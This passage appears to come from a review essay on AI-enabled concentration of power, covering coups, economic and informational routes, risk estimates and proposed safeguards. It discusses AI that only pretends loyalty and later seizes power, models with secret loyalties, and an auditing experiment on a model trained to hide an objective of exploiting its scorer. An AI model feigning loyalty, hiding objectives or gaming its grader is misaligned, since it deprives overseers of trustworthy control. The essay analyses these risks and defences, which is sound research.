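The estimate also assumes that AI will match top human experts by 2030 and that the company will use all its chips to run copies, leaving none to train new models or serve customers. It assumes the copies never have to wait for one another, for an experiment or for a machine. Most of these workers would have no bodies. Robots that could replace soldiers would require further technical progress and factories, although Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall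 from $18 an hour to less than $1.

Davidson and colleagues claim that one AI project could put orders of magnitude more labour into weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. That holds only if the number of AI workers is near the upper end of the estimated range. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. Five billion AI workers would outnumber them 250 to one, but 5 million would be only a quarter as many. A coup might need far less labour, and even 5 million workers would be more than three times Amazon's workforce.

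### Coups with aligned and misaligned AI

Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger exists whether or not researchers solve the alignment problem. If they do, a leader could align AI with their own wishes instead of the good of society. If they fail without realising it, a leader might attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup could succeed until the AI seized power for itself. AI that was clearly misaligned would pose less danger of a coup, since few leaders would rely on it for one.

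The obvious objection is that a leader who relies on misaligned AI may be handing power to the AI. A leader plotting a coup has to trust it with weapons and strategy, and can't easily use people to keep it in check, so an attempted coup might make an AI takeover much more likely. Davidson and colleagues can accept this, because the coup would still have happened and most people would still have lost their say. The objection matters more for value lock-in, because a leader could take control with secretly disloyal AI but could not rely on it to preserve their values.

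### Wealth and information

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile covers a wider danger than coups. She defines extreme power concentration as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. She describes two routes to it besides power grabs, and thinks they are most dangerous when all three combine.

One route to control is economic. Governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have more reason to please the companies. Elections might continue but happen too rarely to keep up with events.

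In a more extreme version, one company or country grows until it is much richer than everyone else combined. If it started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. Davidson and colleagues note that a company could buy control of most of a country's resources and become its government in practice, without violence or breaking the law.

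Reaching half of world output would be difficult, since no country now has more than a quarter and no company has even 1%. However, about half of world output pays for human labour, so a monopoly on AI that could do nearly all of that work might earn an enormous share. Hadshar adds that the leader might not stay ahead, because it would have to give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept that a faction within it might later use the same strategy. She considers all the economic routes quite speculative.

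The other route is to interfere with what people can know. Companies and governments could hide what their AI can do, or use it to run lobbying campaigns tailored to individual legislators. Some of the interference might be unintentional. Careless training could bias AI advisers towards the company that built them, and people who rely on those advisers to follow fast-moving events could absorb the bias.

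Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies AI advisers to the government council that oversees AI development. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually built by one of the two companies, hear persuasive arguments for the merger. Apex's executives eventually become powerful enough to seize control of the council but don't need to. Hadshar says this route is the least studied and probably would not produce extreme concentration of power alone. It would mainly stop people from noticing and resisting the other routes.

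### Losing influence without a power grab

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the loss of the same check on power, but its argument does not require anyone to plot a takeover. People influence economies and states directly, for example by shopping and voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think they have more influence through being needed. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, offer a partial precedent for what happens when that need weakens. They depend less on taxing their citizens, who tend to be less involved in politics.

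Competition could remove people from all these roles. A company that kept slow human managers would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a government that kept human officers might fear falling behind its rivals. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and every owner wanted only profit or security. Remedies could also shift the problem. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

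*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction while voters still had the power to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back could end up weaker than those that didn't. That is a good reason to doubt that one country could stop the process alone, but it doesn't rule out an international agreement.

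In Hadshar's account, gradual disempowerment overlaps with extreme power concentration. The same economic pressures could leave a few people in charge, or could give AI systems all the influence and leave no human in charge. In the second case, people could permanently lose power without any group having locked in its values. A gradual loss of influence could also make a deliberate seizure of power easier, because people whose work and taxes the state no longer needs have little to withhold from a usurper.

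### From one state to the whole world

A successful coup would give a small group control of one state. As Hadshar points out, not even the most powerful government makes all the important decisions about the future, so the group could still be far from controlling the world.

Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the country that leads in AI could close that gap. They had in mind the United States, or possibly China in the future. Such a country might use its lead to stop others from developing powerful AI, to invent weapons that change the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or to keep its economy growing faster than the rest of the world's. Whoever had seized that country could then effectively control the world and use AI to preserve their goals, as *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

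They also consider rulers whose power never extends beyond their own borders. Outsiders could prevent those rulers from locking in their values, unless countries had signed permanent treaties of non-interference. Hadshar adds that if states could use AI to bind themselves permanently, a regime could threaten other states into recognising it for ever.

Davidson and colleagues devote only a short passage and two footnotes to this argument, and each step in it could fail. Rivals with nuclear weapons would have strong reasons to act before another country's lead became decisive, and a coup might disrupt the companies that produced the lead. The argument is most convincing if there is an intelligence explosion, because the same rapid progress could let a few people take over their own country and give that country an overwhelming advantage abroad. Without one, a group might use loyal AI to capture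 a state and still face rivals with AI about as good as its own.

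## Estimates of the risk and proposed safeguards

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate, published in Forethought's newsletter in November, assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem in time. A group counts as in control if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it, or if it sets the goals of the AI systems that run the world and then steps back.

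### How Torges reaches 23%

Torges sorts the routes to control by who takes power: the leader of an autocracy, the leader of a democracy, the head of an AI company, or a coalition of these. He estimates the risk from each route as a range, based on his gut estimates and a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, so it can make his judgments more consistent but adds no outside evidence. He then adds up the midpoints of the ranges.

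Adding the probabilities of the routes is valid if the routes are mutually exclusive, since only one group can end up in control. However, the midpoints may be too high. For a range of 2–10%, the midpoint is 6%, but the geometric mean, which suits uncertainty about ratios, is 4.5%. Torges accepts that the total could be a few points lower. Including less likely routes, such as a takeover by military officers, might raise the total to about 25%.

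One of the two largest risks, at 2–10%, is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its leader already faces few checks at home, so would not need a coup. But the autocracy would have to catch up, perhaps by stealing models, sabotaging competitors or investing on a huge scale. Torges thinks slower AI progress would favour autocracies, because industrial capacity would then matter more. The other large risk is that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Torges also includes a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which he says *AI-Enabled Coups* and the 80,000 Hours profile leave out.

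Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8%. Torges thinks the main obstacle would be the company's own government, because it could notice the threat and is strong enough to end it. This reasoning holds as long as the government can see what the company is doing. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a case in which it could not. After an intelligence explosion, the police and army might depend entirely on the leading company's AI for protection, even from that same AI. If this case is likely, the estimate should be higher than 8%.

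Torges also has to estimate the chance of going from ruling one country to ruling the world, a step for which *AI-Enabled Coups* gives only a thin argument. He assumes a 70% chance that some country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals, and says he is fairly uncertain about this figure. Halving it would roughly halve the estimated probability of every route except the deal between leaders.

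### From control to value lock-in

The 23% is not the chance of value lock-in. It is conditional on two uncertain events, and a group that nobody can remove might still change its mind. The following calculation uses made-up numbers for the missing steps. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved in time:

0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.092, or about 9%

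This estimate assumes that no humans keep lasting control if alignment fails, since AI systems would probably take power from whoever relied on them. If there is also a 50% chance that the rulers fix their values permanently, the risk of lock-in is 4.6%. A 10% chance would make it 0.9%, and a 90% chance 8.3%. Even 4.6% is high for an existential risk, but it depends on three invented inputs and one person's judgment.

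### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed many more people about a milder outcome. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations.

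Power centralisation was among the five risks with the highest expected severity. It was also one of only five that the experts thought had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations.

The list of risks comes from an earlier classification by Peter Slattery and colleagues. They describe power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, which makes society more unequal. A few companies could concentrate power in this way without governing anyone. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low. It was more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching the threshold.

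Some experts may have been thinking of lock-in, because the scale included "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophic harm, but we can't tell how many from the averages. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The survey is decent evidence that many experts take concentrated power seriously, but it neither supports nor undermines Torges's 23%.

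### Why power might stay distributed

The 80,000 Hours profile gives several reasons why extreme power concentration might not happen. AI companies could rely less on expensive training and more on computation when models are used, which more firms could afford. An intelligence explosion might never start, or might stall and let others catch up. If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will get better and better AI, which could even out differences in ability. AI could also make government more transparent and help large numbers of people make decisions directly. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, since they could lose out to a rival.

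Rose Hadshar replies that society may not have time to adapt. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, she doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries, at human speed, will automatically work at AI speed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, adds that democracies prevent coups mainly through shared ideas of legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these safeguards depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate.

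These replies give reasons adaptation could fail, but the profile acknowledges that it could succeed. The outcome depends in large part on how fast AI progresses, as do rivals' chances of catching up.

Another argument the profile lists against working on the problem is that concentrating power might reduce other risks from AI. Cotra argues that keeping several companies level would stop any one of them from dominating, but the tighter race would leave less room for work on alignment and on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Wide access to dangerous capabilities also gives terrorists more opportunities.

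Davidson and colleagues answer the point about terrorists by recommending that several trusted parties share dangerous capabilities under monitoring. A coup is most likely when only one actor has access, and giving access to auditors and legislators as well helps terrorists very little. This also eases Cotra's problem, because auditors can use a company's best model without competing in the race. But it leaves only one developer, and the auditors would depend on that developer for continued access.

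### Safeguards for each risk factor

Davidson and colleagues match their proposals to the ways a coup could happen. To counter singular loyalty, they would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to take part in coups. Government AI would not serve partisan interests. They would also divide command of military AI so that no one person controls enough of it to seize power. Important orders could need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

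The law is an imperfect guide for these systems. Authorities may disagree about it, and it may permit some steps towards a coup, such as building secret loyalties into a model. Davidson and colleagues would prohibit those steps separately. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law before giving the order, so a law-following army protects better against sudden coups than against leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power.

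Audits are the main safeguard against secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. They also want companies to split development between teams, have several people review all the code, and regularly check that nobody has altered a finished model. Company security has to work against senior executives too, because they are well placed to demand special access.

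*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) suggests that an auditor's access matters a great deal. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. This is encouraging, but the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, not to serve a person. The auditors also knew they were taking part in an exercise and did not face a company using much stronger AI to hide something from them. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits would succeed.

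Davidson and colleagues also propose that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one company's systems would not affect the whole army and systems from different suppliers could monitor each other. This is not enough by itself. Davidson has suggested that 10% of military AI could carry out a coup if the rest did nothing, and with three equal suppliers, each would provide a third. To stop a coup by one supplier's systems, the other two suppliers' systems would have to be ready to resist and agree on whom they were defending.

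Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards against exclusive access for different AI capabilities. AI that helps with strategy would be shared widely, in most cases with the public. Companies would give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, and several government bodies would oversee military AI. Companies would also disclose what their best models can do and how they use them internally, because a dangerous model might never be sold. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could get so far ahead that nobody outside it could check its work.

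They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Some would be harder to remove than others, because no single person could cancel a contract term that software enforces or dismiss an independent regulator. They also hope that safeguards will prevent the opportunity for a coup from arising, since some leaders may consider one only once it looks easy. That is plausible for the plotters they think most likely, who start out wanting much less power, but it is less reassuring about someone who already intends to take over.

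Their proposals are designed for democracies, so most would do little about Torges's autocracy route. The midpoint of his estimate for that route is 6 points, about a quarter of his total of 23. Strong security is an exception, because measures that keep executives from tampering with a model can also help stop a foreign government from stealing it.

### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. This directly addresses exclusive access, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released. But it conflicts with Davidson and colleagues' advice on dangerous capabilities, because a company would have to sell its best hacking model to everyone or stop using it. The rule also equalises access to a model but not how much of it people can afford to run, so a company with most of the world's AI chips could still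 run far more copies than its customers could.

Cotra's second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly change this. It would limit company leaders more directly than her first proposal. Cotra says both proposals need a third party to verify compliance. For the second, that party would need deep access, because a model with a secret loyalty would look law-abiding to its users.

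### Company rules, outside assessors and the White House accord

AI companies have adopted rules of this kind voluntarily. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, directs Claude to refuse to help any person or small group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. The stated reason is that Claude's refusal could take the place of refusals by human soldiers and officials. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, committed the company to not allowing the models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

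The rule in Anthropic's constitution explicitly applies to the company itself, so it formally binds the company's leaders. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, and the January version covers only its mainline, general-access models. A chief executive planning a coup would want a specialised model, or one trained without the rule. The published rule would still be of some use, because employees would know that such a model broke it.

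Outside assessors could help detect this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors have much better access than the team that failed in the 2025 experiment. They can warn people about a leader's conduct but cannot stop it, and their access depends on the companies' consent.

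On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. James Görgen (2026) criticises it in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* as self-regulation endorsed by the state. The accord calls itself "morally binding", recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the accord now had deadlines. Six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

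An audit that reports to a company's board could restrain a chief executive who does not control the board, since the board can dismiss them. Standards that are not yet due will determine whether the auditors look for secret loyalties or for executives with special access to models. The commitments are the companies' own and do not limit the president.

### Whether oversight would strengthen the head of government

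Most of Torges's 23% involves a head of government, so giving governments more power over AI companies carries its own risk. Powers to inspect a company, approve its models or dictate the models' rules would make it harder for the company's leader to seize control, but they could also help a president make the company's AI loyal to the president. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch argues that full or partial nationalisation is much more likely than a takeover by a company, and worries about how much say the executive branch would have over the values of the most advanced AI.

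In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War came into conflict over which military uses of its models the company would permit. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power. A company that can refuse a government's demands limits that government's power, but it is also a private body deciding what an elected government may do.

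Davidson and colleagues would handle this by dividing oversight. Members of the legislature from all major parties would receive the same information as the executive, and contracts would let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. This is better than leaving the companies alone, because a president without formal powers over them could still make a private deal with a chief executive, and no one else would be entitled to know about it. Divided oversight works only while the legislature and courts are independent of the president. Where one party controls all three, giving the government more power over AI companies could make it easier to follow the routes Torges estimates are most likely.
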